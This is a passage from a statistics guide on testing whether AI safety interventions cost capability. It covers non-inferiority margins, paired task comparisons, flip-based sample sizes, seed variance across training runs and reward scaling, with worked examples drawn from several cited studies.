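| 10% | 20% | 2.2% |

An absolute margin of 2 percentage points treats losses as equal even when their effects differ. A 2-point loss means that a system that solves 10% of very hard research problems would solve a fifth fewer of them, while a system that gets 98% of invoices right would get twice as many wrong.

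A researcher can test a relative margin in much the same way. To show that a system keeps at least 95% of the reference score, the researcher tests whether the new score minus 0.95 times the reference score is above zero. That allows a loss of 4.5 points from a score of 90 but only 0.5 points from a score of 10. If failures cost money or cause harm, the researcher can instead limit the increase in the failure rate, for instance to 10%. The developer should choose the scale before seeing the results, because switching scales also changes the margin.

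The warfarin example shows that a trial can pass with an absolute margin and fail with a ratio margin. The SPORTIF V trial compared warfarin with a newer drug, ximelagatran, using an absolute margin of 2 percentage points a year. Strokes and similar clots were rare, at about 1.2% a year with warfarin and 1.6% with ximelagatran. The interval for the difference stayed well below 2 points, so the trial passed. But the margin was large enough to allow nearly triple the risk seen with warfarin. On the ratio scale, the interval reached about 2.1, which is above both the FDA's M2 of 1.38 and its M1 of 1.9.

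A similar problem arises in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026), Resemble AI's paper on its own detector of AI-generated speech, written with a co-author from Deutsche Telekom. The paper tests whether the detector is equally accurate across groups of speakers and kinds of speech, using equivalence margins of ±2 percentage points and 99% intervals. Accuracy was 98.7% for speakers from the eastern United States and 97.7% for speakers from the west. The interval for the gap, from 0.3 to 1.7 points, lies inside the margin, so the paper calls the groups equivalent. But the error rates are 1.3% and 2.3%, so the detector errs about 77% more often on western speakers. Its overall error rate is only 1.7%, which is less than the margin.

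### Borrowing a margin from another field

Müller and colleagues compare their 2-point margin with those of three clinical trials. CAP-IT, which tested lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia, had a margin of 8 points on the share of children who needed more antibiotics. In AMPLIFY, a trial of a treatment for blood clots, the margin was 3.5 points on the rate of further clots or death. In SECOND-LINE, it was 12 points on the share of HIV patients whose virus was under control. Müller and colleagues note that their margin is tighter than all three and that their confidence level is also stricter.

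Both statements are true, but they don't justify the margin. The trials' margins differ by a factor of more than three, which is unsurprising when the outcomes range from another course of antibiotics to death. If the margin for antibiotic re-treatment doesn't carry over to blood clots, there is little reason to think it carries over to speech detection. Children in CAP-IT who took less amoxicillin also avoided some unnecessary medicine, which was a reason to tolerate slightly more re-treatment, whereas nobody benefits when a detector works less well for speakers from one region. The stricter confidence level provides stronger evidence that the gap is below 2 points, but it doesn't show that a gap of nearly 2 points is harmless.

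Müller and colleagues also defend the margin by splitting some of their recordings at random into two halves of 1,280. Two of the four random splits failed the ±2-point test, although any difference between the halves was due to chance. These failures show that 1,280 recordings per group are often too few for that margin, though Müller and colleagues take them as a sign that the test is demanding. Larger groups would fail a ±0.5-point test too, and that wouldn't tell us whether 0.5 points is the right limit.

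AI researchers can adopt medicine's way of arguing for a margin. A developer can ask what the reference system's advantage is worth, how much of it users could give up, and what the safety intervention offers in return. The answers will differ between a chatbot and a medical assistant, even if both lose the same number of points on the same benchmark.

### Fixing the margin and reporting several

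Researchers often choose a round number when they have no known effect or cost to base the limit on. Abbasloo and Cheng chose 5 points for their test of whether models keep their answers under challenge, and a study of preference training discussed later uses ±5 points. A round number can be sensible, but unless the researchers explain it, readers can't tell whether they considered the limit carefully or just picked a familiar figure.

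Fixing the margin in advance at least stops researchers from fitting it to the result. Brom requires this and notes that the FDA does too. Fixing a formula in advance gives weaker protection than fixing a number. Chen and Pan chose their formula before comparing any method with the full outside judge, but the resulting margin depends on scores from the same experiment. If training without outside judging had gone even worse, every other method would have had an easier test.

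Researchers can also report results at several margins, as Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) do in *Response drift across frontier large language models*. They had 47 people compare answers from ten language models with expert-checked reference answers. Eight of the models departed from the references by similar amounts, between 77.6% and 80.5% on the study's scale. At the preset margin of 5 points, all 28 pairs of these models were equivalent, as they would be at any wider margin. At 3 points, 24 pairs were equivalent. The other four involved the models at the extremes, such as Llama at 77.6% and Qwen at 80.5%, whose gap of 2.9 points left almost no room for uncertainty within a 3-point margin.

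Reporting several margins doesn't increase the risk of a statistical error, because all the verdicts come from one confidence bound. If the lower bound on Δ is −3.6, the data rule out losses of 4, 5 and 7 points but not a loss of 3. Each of these statements is wrong only if the true loss is larger than 3.6 points, and the true loss exceeds the limit given by a valid 95% bound at most 5% of the time. If the developer named 3 points as the main margin before the test, the test still hasn't shown non-inferiority, and the verdict at 4 points is extra information for readers who would accept a larger loss.

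## What can a small set of paired tasks rule out?

In the 50-task example from the first section, the reference system solved 43 tasks and the system with the intervention solved 41. Both systems attempted the same tasks, but the calculation in that section treated their scores as independent samples and gave a lower bound of about −16 points. A paired comparison uses both systems' results on each task, and it can usually rule out smaller losses with the same data.

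### Lost and gained tasks

Every task falls into one of four cells. The letters stand for the number of tasks in each cell.

| | Solved with the intervention | Failed with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the reference system | a | b (lost) |
| Failed by the reference system | c (gained) | d |

With n tasks in total, the reference system scores (a + b)/n and the system with the intervention scores (a + c)/n. The a cancels when we subtract, so the observed difference is

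Δ̂ = (c − b)/n.

For the standard error, give each task a value of −1 if the intervention lost it, +1 if the intervention gained it, and 0 otherwise. Δ̂ is the average of these values, and the usual formula for the standard error of an average becomes

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The noise comes from the b + c flips, the tasks that one system solves and the other fails. Tasks that both systems solve or both fail matter only because they add to n. (If a benchmark gives partial credit, the developer can take the difference in score on each task and use the standard deviation of those differences, divided by √n.)

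Scores of 43 and 41 fit many different numbers of flips, and the lower bound depends heavily on which number is right.

| Lost | Gained | SE (points) | Lower bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.8 | −8.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.9 | −12.0 |
| 7 | 5 | 6.9 | −15.4 |
| 9 | 7 | 8.0 | −17.1 |

A reader who has only the two totals can't tell which row applies, so the developer should publish b and c along with the scores. The developer also has to save each task's result under the same label for both systems, because nobody can do the paired analysis later from the totals alone.

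Pairing usually helps because the same tasks are easy or hard for both systems. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) develops non-inferiority tests for classifiers that share a test set. It calculates the variance of the difference between two scores by adding their variances and subtracting twice their covariance, which measures how far the systems succeed and fail together. A safety intervention typically leaves most of a system unchanged, so the covariance is large and subtracting it removes much of the noise. If the two systems' results were unrelated, they would get different results on about 13 of the 50 tasks, and pairing would remove almost none of the noise.

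### Ten flips in 100 tasks

Now suppose that a developer runs 100 tasks, and the intervention loses 5 and gains 5. The score is 86% both times. The standard error is √10/100, or about 3.2 points, so the lower bound on Δ is

0 − 1.645 × 3.16 ≈ −5.2 points.

The developer has observed no loss at all, but can't rule out a loss of 5 points. (An unpaired analysis of the same scores would give a bound of about −8.1, and would need about 240 tasks to match the paired one.)

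The standard significance test for paired successes and failures is McNemar's test, from 1947. If the intervention makes no difference on average, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. In the exact version of the test, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. A split of 5 and 5 is as even as possible, so p = 1.

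McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the two systems disagree, so even a p-value of 1 doesn't show how large a loss, in points, is compatible with the data. The p-value would still be 1 with 5 losses and 5 gains among 1,000 tasks, but the lower bound would be about −0.5 points instead of −5.2.

The number of flips also limits what the test can detect. With five flips, the most uneven result is five losses and no gains, which gives a two-sided p of 0.0625. So a comparison with five or fewer flips can never reach significance at the 5% level. On a 20-task benchmark, an intervention could turn five passes into failures, a quarter of the tasks, and the developer could still report "no significant difference".

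Power is low even with ten flips. Suppose the intervention lowers the true pass rate by 3 percentage points and flips 10% of tasks, 6.5% from pass to fail and 3.5% from fail to pass. With 100 tasks, a two-sided McNemar's test at the 5% level would detect the drop only about 16% of the time, by the normal approximation. The exact test is more conservative and would detect it even less often.

### How many tasks a margin needs

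The developer can work out in advance how many tasks a non-inferiority test needs. Suppose the intervention has no true effect, and the developer wants an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. The test passes if Δ̂ is above −δ + 1.645 × SE. When the true difference is zero, Δ̂ is above −0.842 × SE 80% of the time. The margin therefore has to be at least

δ = (1.645 + 0.842) × SE.

If a share f of the tasks flip and the true difference is zero, SE is √(f/n). Substituting this and solving for n gives

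n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × f / δ² ≈ 6.2 × f / δ².

At a flip rate of 10%, the developer needs about 250 tasks for a margin of 5 points and about 1,550 for a margin of 2 points. The table gives rounded figures for other cases.

| Flip rate | δ = 10 points | δ = 5 points | δ = 3 points | δ = 2 points | δ = 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 120 | 340 | 770 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 60 | 250 | 690 | 1,550 | 6,200 |
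| 20% | 120 | 490 | 1,370 | 3,100 | 12,400 |
| 30% | 190 | 740 | 2,060 | 4,640 | 18,600 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed, while halving the flip rate only halves that number. The smallest entries are too low because the normal approximation is poor when the expected number of flips is small.

These figures also assume that the intervention doesn't lower the score. If the developer expects it to lower the score by 1 point and the margin is 3, the formula should use the 2-point difference instead of 3. At a flip rate of 10%, that raises the requirement from about 690 tasks to about 1,550. A developer who expects a small loss but plans for none will often get an inconclusive result.

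The developer also has to guess the flip rate before running the comparison. Counting the flips between two runs of the reference system is an obvious way to estimate it, but can give a figure that is much too low. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) report data that show this problem. They study language models made of many subnetworks, called experts, of which only a few process each piece of text. Running even fewer experts makes the model faster, and they test whether it also makes the model more likely to answer harmful requests. The change they test is a speed-up rather than a safety intervention, and their score is the share of 472 requests that get a harmful answer, but flips work the same way.

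Qwen1.5-MoE, one of the models tested, normally uses four experts. When it used three on plainly worded requests, 14 answers turned from safe to harmful and 14 turned from harmful to safe. The net change was zero, with a 95% interval of ±2.1 points. Rerunning the unchanged model with the requests in a different order flipped only 9 answers, 4 one way and 5 the other.

For a test with a 3-point margin, the formula gives a sample size of about 130 requests if the flip rate comes from the rerun. At the flip rate observed with three experts, the test needed about 410 requests, and 130 would have given it only about a 40% chance of passing. A rerun is a guide to the minimum flip rate, because the intervention will usually add more flips. A small pilot with the intervention switched on is more useful for planning.

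The rerun also shows that a net change of zero can hide real changes. Potraghloo and colleagues found that 28 flips was more than they would expect from rerun noise (p = 0.00002), so removing an expert did change the model's behaviour on some requests, but the changes cancelled out in the total. In another model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, running four experts instead of six produced 26 flips, but 21 of them were towards harmful answers, and harmful answers rose by 3.4 points (p = 0.002).

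### Noise in the unchanged system

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even if it always picks the most likely next word, though many developers assume otherwise. Potraghloo and colleagues used this setting for these comparisons and still got flips, because graphics processors that handle many requests in a batch don't reproduce their calculations exactly. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

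These flips can add up to a visible difference in the share of harmful answers. In a rerun of the unchanged Ling-lite model on plain requests, 10 answers turned harmful and 3 turned safe, which raised the share by 1.5 points. When the same model ran with five experts instead of six, 10 answers flipped each way, so the share stayed the same. The share therefore changed more in the rerun of the unchanged model than in the run of the modified one. One rerun of another unchanged model, OLMoE, on plain requests produced a statistically significant change of −1.3 points.

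That was probably an ordinary false alarm. Of 84 rerun comparisons, including some on requests wrapped in jailbreak text, four reached p < 0.05, close to the 4.2 or so expected by chance, so McNemar's test was working as it should. But if a developer runs the reference system only once, random variation in that run affects every later comparison. Potraghloo and colleagues therefore ran each of their main reference models five times and checked key results against every run. This accounts for the noise of running a fixed model, but not for variation between training runs, which the next section covers.

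### When few tasks flip, or none

Suppose a developer runs 50 tasks and none flips. The formula gives a standard error of zero, so the lower bound is also zero. Taken literally, that bound would rule out any loss, which 50 tasks can't do.

An exact calculation gives a sensible answer. If the intervention loses a share q of all tasks like these, the chance of seeing no losses among n tasks is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that the data don't reject at the 5% level is the one that makes this chance exactly 5%, so the upper bound on the loss rate is

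q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 50 tasks, this is 5.8%. The quick approximation 3/n gives 6%. Gains can only offset losses, so the net loss can't be larger than the loss rate, and 5.8 points is also a safe bound on the net loss.

By this bound, a developer who sees no losses needs at least 59 tasks to rule out a drop of 5 points, 149 to rule out 2 points and 299 to rule out 1 point. With a 5-point margin, a 30-task benchmark is too small to show non-inferiority, even if no task's result flips.

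The normal approximation is also unreliable with one or two flips. With 60 tasks and a margin of 5 points, an intervention that loses exactly 5% of tasks and gains none should pass no more than 5% of the time. Under the normal approximation, it passes if the sample contains at most one loss, which happens about 19% of the time. This is because a sample with few losses gives both a good estimate and a small standard error. Bootstrap intervals, which repeatedly resample the observed tasks, have a similar weakness, because resampling tasks that never flipped can't produce a flip.

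In 1998 the statistician Toshiro Tango published a score interval for paired data that avoids most of this problem, and Potraghloo and colleagues use it for their equivalence tests. For each possible value of Δ, the method estimates how noisy the data would be if that value were true, and keeps the value if the observed result would not be surprising. A true loss of 5 points requires at least 5% of tasks to flip, so the method never tests a 5-point loss with a standard error of zero.

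The table compares the one-sided 95% lower bounds from the normal interval and from Tango's.

| Tasks | Lost | Gained | Normal bound (points) | Tango bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | −5.2 | −5.7 |

In the 60-task example, Tango's method passes the intervention only if the sample has no losses, which happens 4.6% of the time. The method is still an approximation, and with no flips in 50 tasks its bound is a little less cautious than the exact bound of 5.8 percentage points. When the decision matters and few tasks flip, the developer can use an exact method, which checks every possible flip rate and uses the worst case to guarantee that the error rate stays within the chosen limit. However, exact tests often have less power.

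*Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) studies agents that have to follow rules about their actions, such as authenticating a customer before issuing a refund. One experiment adds a guard that remembers which tool calls failed and blocks similar calls on later tasks. It uses 15 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer. Claude Haiku 3, an older language model, solved 3 tasks without the guard and 1 with it, losing two and gaining none. As the paper points out, when only two tasks change outcome, the two-sided p-value can't be below 0.5, so the result could not have been significant.

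The reported "exact-conditional" 95% interval for this change runs from −13 to +9 points. Its lower end equals the observed loss of two tasks out of 15, because the method fixes the number of flips at two and the interval reflects only how they might have split between losses and gains. The interval could therefore never extend below −13 points, although another 15 tasks might well contain more flips. Fixing the number of flips is fine when testing for zero difference, but it is a poor basis for ruling out a loss. With two losses among 15 tasks, the exact upper bound on the loss rate is about 36%.

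### Repeated runs are not new tasks

Running the same tasks again is easier than finding new ones, so a developer may try to enlarge a small benchmark by repeating it. Suppose the developer with 100 tasks runs each one ten times, and each system gets the same result on a task every time. The results now contain 1,000 pairs, with 50 losses and 50 gains, all from the same ten tasks. With these numbers, the paired formula gives a standard error of 1.0 points instead of 3.2, and the lower bound rises from −5.2 to −1.6. But the developer has learned nothing about other tasks.

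To avoid this mistake, the analysis has to treat the task as the unit. Hong and colleagues use a cluster-robust variance, a long-established method in statistics and economics, which allows results within a group to be related in any way as long as the groups are independent. For a difference in solve rates, it adds up each task's gains minus losses over its runs before calculating the noise:

SE = √(Σ(Dᵢ − mᵢΔ̂)²) / N.

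Dᵢ is the total for task i, mᵢ is its number of runs and N is the total number of pairs. In the example, ten tasks have totals of +10 or −10 and the rest have totals of zero, so the standard error is √1,000/1,000, or 3.2 points, the same as before the repeats.

Repeats do help if the outcomes vary from run to run. The squared standard error is then roughly

(variation between tasks + variation between runs / m) / n,

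where m is the number of runs per task. Extra runs reduce only the second part. Suppose that half of the variation in the 100-task example comes from tasks that the intervention consistently makes harder or easier, and the other half from luck within each run. Ten runs per task would then reduce the standard error from 3.2 points to about 2.3, and no number of runs could take it below 2.2. The developer could get to 2.2 by running 200 tasks once each.

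The same correction applies to different tasks that are closely related, such as bugs from one code repository or questions about one document. If an intervention makes a model worse at working with one repository, the model may fail every task from that repository. Hong and colleagues find in simulations that methods that ignore such groups underestimate the variability. Their own method requires a large number of independent groups, so it would not fix this problem for a benchmark of 500 tasks from five repositories.

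### Fifteen tasks, six variants

Shihab and colleagues also tested their guard for non-inferiority, with a preset margin of 0.10 in average reward. They compared agents with and without the guard on the same 15 tasks in each of six run variants. Four variants failed the test only because the interval was wider than the margin. They describe this as a sign of too little data rather than evidence of harm.

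Two of the six variants used the same configuration of Haiku. The guard lowered the average reward by 0.133, equivalent to two tasks, in one of them and raised it by the same amount in the other. A developer who had run only the second variant could have announced a gain of 13 points.

Shihab and colleagues pooled all six variants and resampled by task, and found an average difference of zero, with an interval from −0.089 to +0.100. The lower end is above the margin of −0.10, so the pooled result passes by the usual rule. They nevertheless conclude that 15 tasks can't establish non-inferiority. Their caution is reasonable, because the pooled figure averages over different models and configurations, while a developer will deploy only one. Bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow with so few independent tasks, and a standard correction would move the lower end to about −0.10. The tasks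 weren't fully independent either, because what the guard learned on earlier tasks affected later ones, and the researchers tried only one order.

Treating all 90 pairs as independent, instead of resampling by task, gave an only slightly narrower interval, from −0.089 to +0.089. If each task had responded to the guard the same way in all six variants, the correct interval would have been more than twice as wide. Most of the variation therefore seems to have come from differences between variants of the same task.

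A single task can also dominate the result when there are so few tasks. With the guard, Haiku's invalid tool calls fell from 36 to 25 over the 15 tasks, but the reduction shrank from 11 calls to 1 when the researchers left out the most influential task.

They estimate that a proper test would need ten to a hundred times as many tasks. The sample-size formula gives a figure near the lower end of that range. In the paired results that they report, two of 15 tasks flipped for Haiku and five of 15 for the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. At those flip rates, a harmless guard would need roughly 80 to 210 tasks for an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 10 points. The τ-bench retail set has 115 tasks, so running all of them would give about a 90% chance at Haiku's flip rate and a little under 60% at Sonnet's. (Flip rates from 15 tasks are rough guesses themselves, which is a reason to plan for more.)

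### Which tasks get counted

A confidence bound applies only to tasks like those in the sample, so it matters how the developer chose them. Shihab and colleagues ran the first 15 retail tasks and say they claim nothing about the other 100. If a benchmark groups its tasks by topic or lists the easy ones first, the first 15 may be unrepresentative. Drawing the same number at random requires no more runs.

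It is worse to choose tasks by how the reference system did on them. A developer might keep only the tasks that the reference system solved because the others can't reveal a loss, but some of those successes were lucky, and even the unchanged system will fail a few of them the next time. The rerun of Qwen1.5-MoE shows how large this effect can be. In the first run on plain requests, 36 of the 472 answers were harmful, and 5 of those 36 turned safe in the rerun. Keeping only those 36 requests would have shown a 14-point fall in harmful answers for an unchanged model, while the change on the full set was −0.2 points.

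Developers may also drop tasks after the runs have started because an agent timed out, crashed, or refused to continue. A safety intervention can cause these failures. A filter may block a harmless request, and a monitor may slow the agent down until it runs out of time. If developers drop those tasks and compare the systems on the rest, they leave out the performance lost to the intervention on those tasks.

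Suppose the reference system solves 86 of 100 tasks. With the intervention, the agent refuses 8 tasks, including 7 that the reference system solved. On the other 92 tasks, it fails 3 that the reference system solved and solves 3 that the reference system failed. The table shows the result with and without the refused tasks.

| Analysis | Lost | Gained | Difference (points) | Lower bound (points) |
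|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused tasks dropped | 3 | 3 | 0 | −4.4 |
| Refused tasks counted as failures | 10 | 3 | −7 | −12.8 |

With a 5-point margin, the intervention passes if the developer drops the refusals and fails badly if the developer counts them. McNemar's test wouldn't show a significant difference in either case, since 10 losses and 3 gains give p = 0.09.

Potraghloo and colleagues saw missing answers of this kind. The model GPT-OSS failed to produce a final answer in 3 of 1,416 responses with its usual four experts, and in 162 with only two. Dropping those responses would have removed 11% of the data, almost all of it because of the change under test. The researchers kept them and had their automated judges read the whole output instead.

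For a capability metric, a task that the system doesn't finish should normally count as a failure, and the developer should set this rule before the runs. If a failure has nothing to do with the intervention, such as a network fault on the test machine, the fair remedy is to rerun the task for both systems. If the cause isn't clear, the developer can calculate the difference twice, counting every missing result first as a failure and then as a success. In the refusal example, the difference would range from −7 to +1 points. If the verdict changes within that range, the developer has to find out what happened to the missing tasks.

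## What changes when the intervention alters training, or the metric is a reward?

If the intervention is a filter or a prompt, the underlying model stays the same, and comparing the model with and without the intervention is usually enough. But many safety interventions change how developers train a model, and training is partly random, so two runs with identical settings but different seeds produce models with different scores.

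A developer could claim that a particular trained model lost no performance, or that the training method causes no loss in general. A large enough set of tasks can support the first claim, because it concerns only one pair of models. The second claim covers all the models that the method might produce, so supporting it requires several training runs with the intervention and several without.

A developer who will deploy the exact model that was tested may need only the first claim. But the comparison doesn't show that the intervention itself was harmless, because an unlucky seed for the reference model could hide a real loss. A developer who plans to use the method on the next model, or a researcher who recommends it to others, needs the second claim.

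### Seed noise and item noise

Knopov and Shvai, whose paper supplied the test statistic used earlier, treat the score of a training run as the method's average over all seeds, plus an effect of this run's seed, plus noise from the particular test items. If each run gets its own sample of items, then

variance of a run's score = σ² + v,

where σ² is the variance between seeds and v is the variance from the items. With n runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is

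SE = √(2(σ² + v) / n).

A larger test set reduces v but does not change σ². Suppose both methods solve 86% of tasks on average, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table shows the standard error of the difference, in points.

| Tasks per run | One run per method | Five runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
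| Unlimited | 1.4 | 0.6 |

With one run per method, the standard error is 1.4 points even with unlimited tasks, which is too large to rule out a 2-point loss when the observed difference is zero. The developer also can't estimate the seed variance from a single run, so they couldn't detect the problem from the data.

Knopov and Shvai simulated comparisons between two equally good methods, with a seed standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they ignored seeds and calculated nominal 95% intervals from the test items alone, the intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Averaging more runs didn't help, because it also made the intervals narrower.

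Developers usually score every run on the same benchmark, so some of the luck in the choice of items affects both methods equally and cancels. They can then use the observed variance between runs of the same method in place of σ² + v. Adding item noise to that variance would be a mistake. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive sentences from negative ones, it would raise the number of runs needed from 5 per method to 20. Because every run uses the same items, the conclusion applies only to the benchmark used, and more runs can't show whether the intervention hurts tasks that the benchmark lacks.

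### Why two runs were almost certain to fail

The experiment that prompted this work compared two ways of training an image model by how well the resulting models detect pictures unlike their training data. TOST gave p = 0.33 at a margin of 0.01. AUROC here is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen unusual picture higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5.

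The standard method scored 0.700 and 0.705 in its two runs, and the new method scored 0.700 and 0.716. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043, almost four times as wide as the range it had to fit inside.

The standard error was 0.0080. Two runs per method give at most two degrees of freedom, so the cut-off is at least 2.92 and the interval extends at least 0.023 on either side of the observed difference. With an interval this wide, the experiment would have failed even if the two methods' averages had been identical. It could have passed only if the runs had happened to land unusually close together, which occurred about 3% of the time in a simulation with the same amount of noise.

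Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number of runs per method:

n ≥ 2(σ² + v)(z₁ + z₂)² / δ².

Here z₁ is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level, and z₂ depends on the power. For an equivalence test with 80% power and no true difference, z₂ is 1.282, because each of the two one-sided tests must pass 90% of the time. With a standard deviation between runs of 0.0080 and a margin of 0.01, the formula gives about 11 runs per method, and a small-sample correction raises this to 12. A non-inferiority test requires only one of the one-sided tests, so z₂ falls to 0.842 and the same calculation gives about 9 runs per method.

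The estimate of 12 runs per method is also based on the assumption that the methods are exactly equal. If the true difference were 0.0056, as observed in the experiment, 12 runs per method would give only a 36% chance of showing equivalence, and 80% power would require about 42 runs per method.

The same reasoning applies to non-inferiority in the next table, which assumes 80% power and no true loss. The table uses a minimum of five runs because the formula is unreliable below that.

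| Seed standard deviation | δ = 1 point | δ = 2 points | δ = 3 points | δ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 point | 14 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 points | 51 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 points | 310 | 79 | 36 | 14 |

The bottom row is realistic for some kinds of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a seed standard deviation of about 5 points for reinforcement learning after initial training. It calculates that an ordinary significance test would need 16 seeds per method to detect a gain of 5 points and about 99 to detect a gain of 2, and notes that almost nobody runs a hundred. The preference-training study covered in the next section used eight seeds, which give 80% power only for margins of at least 1.3 times the seed standard deviation.

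Developers can't retrain a large language model from scratch dozens of times, but they may be able to repeat just the safety training, starting each time from the same pretrained model. Knopov and Shvai point out that a run should include every random stage that the compared methods repeat, so if all the runs share one pretrained model, the result applies only to safety training on that model.

### A thousand seeds and 25 BERTs

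The formula assumes fairly well-behaved noise, so it was tested on two public collections of trained models. One contains a small image classifier trained from 1,000 different seeds. Its average accuracy was 48.7% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, but the worst seed was 8 points below the median.

They repeatedly drew two groups of runs from this collection, so the true difference was zero. At a margin of 1.73 points, the formula gives 12 runs per group and predicts that 83% of comparisons will show equivalence; 79% did. When they shifted one group by exactly the margin, at most about 5.5% of comparisons passed, close to the intended 5%.

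The other collection, MultiBERTs, contains 25 independently trained copies of BERT, an early language model. With the same training recipe, the seed standard deviation was 0.2 points on MNLI, 0.5 on SST-2 and 6.1 on RTE, even though MNLI and RTE both test whether one statement follows from another. Showing equivalence within 1 point on RTE would take 636 runs per method, and even a 5-point margin would take 27. A developer therefore can't assume that seed noise measured on one benchmark applies to another.

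A few runs can be enough when seed noise is low. The full set of 25 copies showed that two learning rates, which control how fast a model changes during training, were equivalent on MNLI to within 1 point, and 99% of the possible sets of five copies led to the same conclusion. For the image classifier, ten seeds showed that two training algorithms were equivalent to within 1 point, but only 7% of the possible sets of five did.

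Unlike using the same tasks, using the same seed numbers for both methods doesn't reliably reduce the noise in the difference between their scores. In one comparison on RTE, scores from matching seeds had a correlation of +0.80, but for the image classifier the correlations were −0.23 and −0.44. A negative correlation makes the difference noisier, so an experiment on the image classifier would need 36 runs in total with matched seeds, compared with 28 with unrelated seeds.

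### Pilots, failed runs and the best of five

The formula needs an estimate of the variance between runs, and a few runs give a poor one. In the AUROC experiment, which had two runs per method, the number of runs actually needed could have been anywhere from 4 to about 430, even under favourable assumptions. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method, followed by a fresh set of runs for the test.

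Small pilots often underestimate the noise. On the thousand-seed collection, developers who relied on the variance estimate from five pilot runs per method would have achieved power of 60% to 66% instead of 80%. One remedy is to use the upper 80% confidence bound on the variance, which for a pilot of this size is about 1.7 times the estimate. That raised the power to between 78% and 80%. At the wider of the two margins tested, it also raised the average total from 34 runs to 50, including the pilot.

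Rare failures are harder to plan for. Suppose an intervention makes one training run in ten collapse, with a loss of 30 points, and leaves the others unharmed. The average loss is 3 points, but five runs have a 59% chance of including no collapse. If the other runs are consistent, the intervention would pass a test at a 3-point margin more than half the time, although the test should pass it only 5% of the time. The developer should report collapsed runs separately, but a few successful runs can't rule out a rare failure.

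Selecting the best run also distorts the comparison. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs scores about 2.3 points above the method's average. A developer who trains five models with the intervention and compares the best one with a single reference run can therefore miss a loss of that size. A fair comparison would apply the same selection to both methods, choose the models on one set of tasks and test them on another.

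### Seeds in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning ran into these problems early. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, also compared an algorithm with itself, using five seeds per group, and got p = 0.031.

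Their second example shows the opposite error. Two versions of an algorithm controlled a simulated running robot and earned average rewards of 4,905 and 3,523 over five seeds each. The usual test gave p = 0.1. If the weaker version had included a safety intervention, the developer could have reported "no significant cost" despite an observed loss of 28%. The lower confidence bound was a loss of about 2,800, more than half of the stronger version's average reward. With five seeds, the test had a 51% chance of missing a true difference as large as the observed one, compared with 19% for ten seeds. When each version was run with ten seeds, the gap was similar and p was 0.0037.

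*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, recommends that researchers with few runs report bootstrap intervals that resample the runs. These intervals can be too narrow when there are few runs, just as they can when there are few tasks. Colas and colleagues found that with five seeds, a simple version of the method gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and they advise against using it with fewer than 20 seeds.

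### A margin for a reward

Most rewards, unlike solve rates, have no natural scale. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten, the best behaviour stays the same, but a loss of 4 becomes a loss of 40. A margin in raw reward is therefore meaningless unless the reader knows what earns a point. Shihab and colleagues could use a margin of 0.10 in average reward because on their tasks it corresponds to 10 percentage points of tasks solved.

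Using a percentage of the reference score doesn't solve the problem. A developer could add 1,000 to the reward for every episode (one complete attempt at the task) without changing which behaviour is best, but allowing a 5% loss would then permit a much larger drop in performance. A percentage also makes little sense when rewards are negative, as in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), where simulated cars had average total rewards of −653 and −468 on one driving task.

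A better unit is the gain over an untrained policy, which is the system's behaviour before it has learned anything. If R₀ is its average reward, then

share of the gain kept = (R_int − R₀) / (R_ref − R₀),

where R_int is the average reward with the intervention and R_ref is the average for the reference system. Multiplying every reward by ten or adding 1,000 to each episode leaves this share unchanged. It works like the clinical method for choosing a margin, with the untrained policy in place of the placebo.

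To test whether the system keeps at least 95% of the gain, the researcher checks whether

R_int − 0.95 × R_ref − 0.05 × R₀

is reliably above zero. Suppose the untrained policy earns 200, the reference system 1,000 and the system with the intervention 980. The result is 20. With ten runs of each and a standard deviation of 50 between runs, the standard error is about 22, so the data don't establish that the system keeps 95%. For a margin of 90%, the result is 60 with a standard error of about 21, which passes.

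Comparing trained policies with an untrained one can also show that a reward is useless for measuring a loss. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's race-track experiments, a run accidentally saved only its untrained policy, which earned an average of 0.30 per episode. Two trained policies from the same group earned 0.19 and 0.27. There was so little evidence of a gain from training that a comparison on this reward could hardly show that an intervention preserved that gain.

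Episode scores are often skewed as well. On the same track, one group of policies had an average collision penalty of 109 per episode, although about 71% of episodes had a penalty of 25 or less, because a few terrible episodes dominated the average. The developer should run enough episodes to estimate each policy's average properly and report how often episodes go badly wrong. Extra episodes only make the estimates for the same policies more precise, so the analysis should still use one average per training run.

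### Three runs against three

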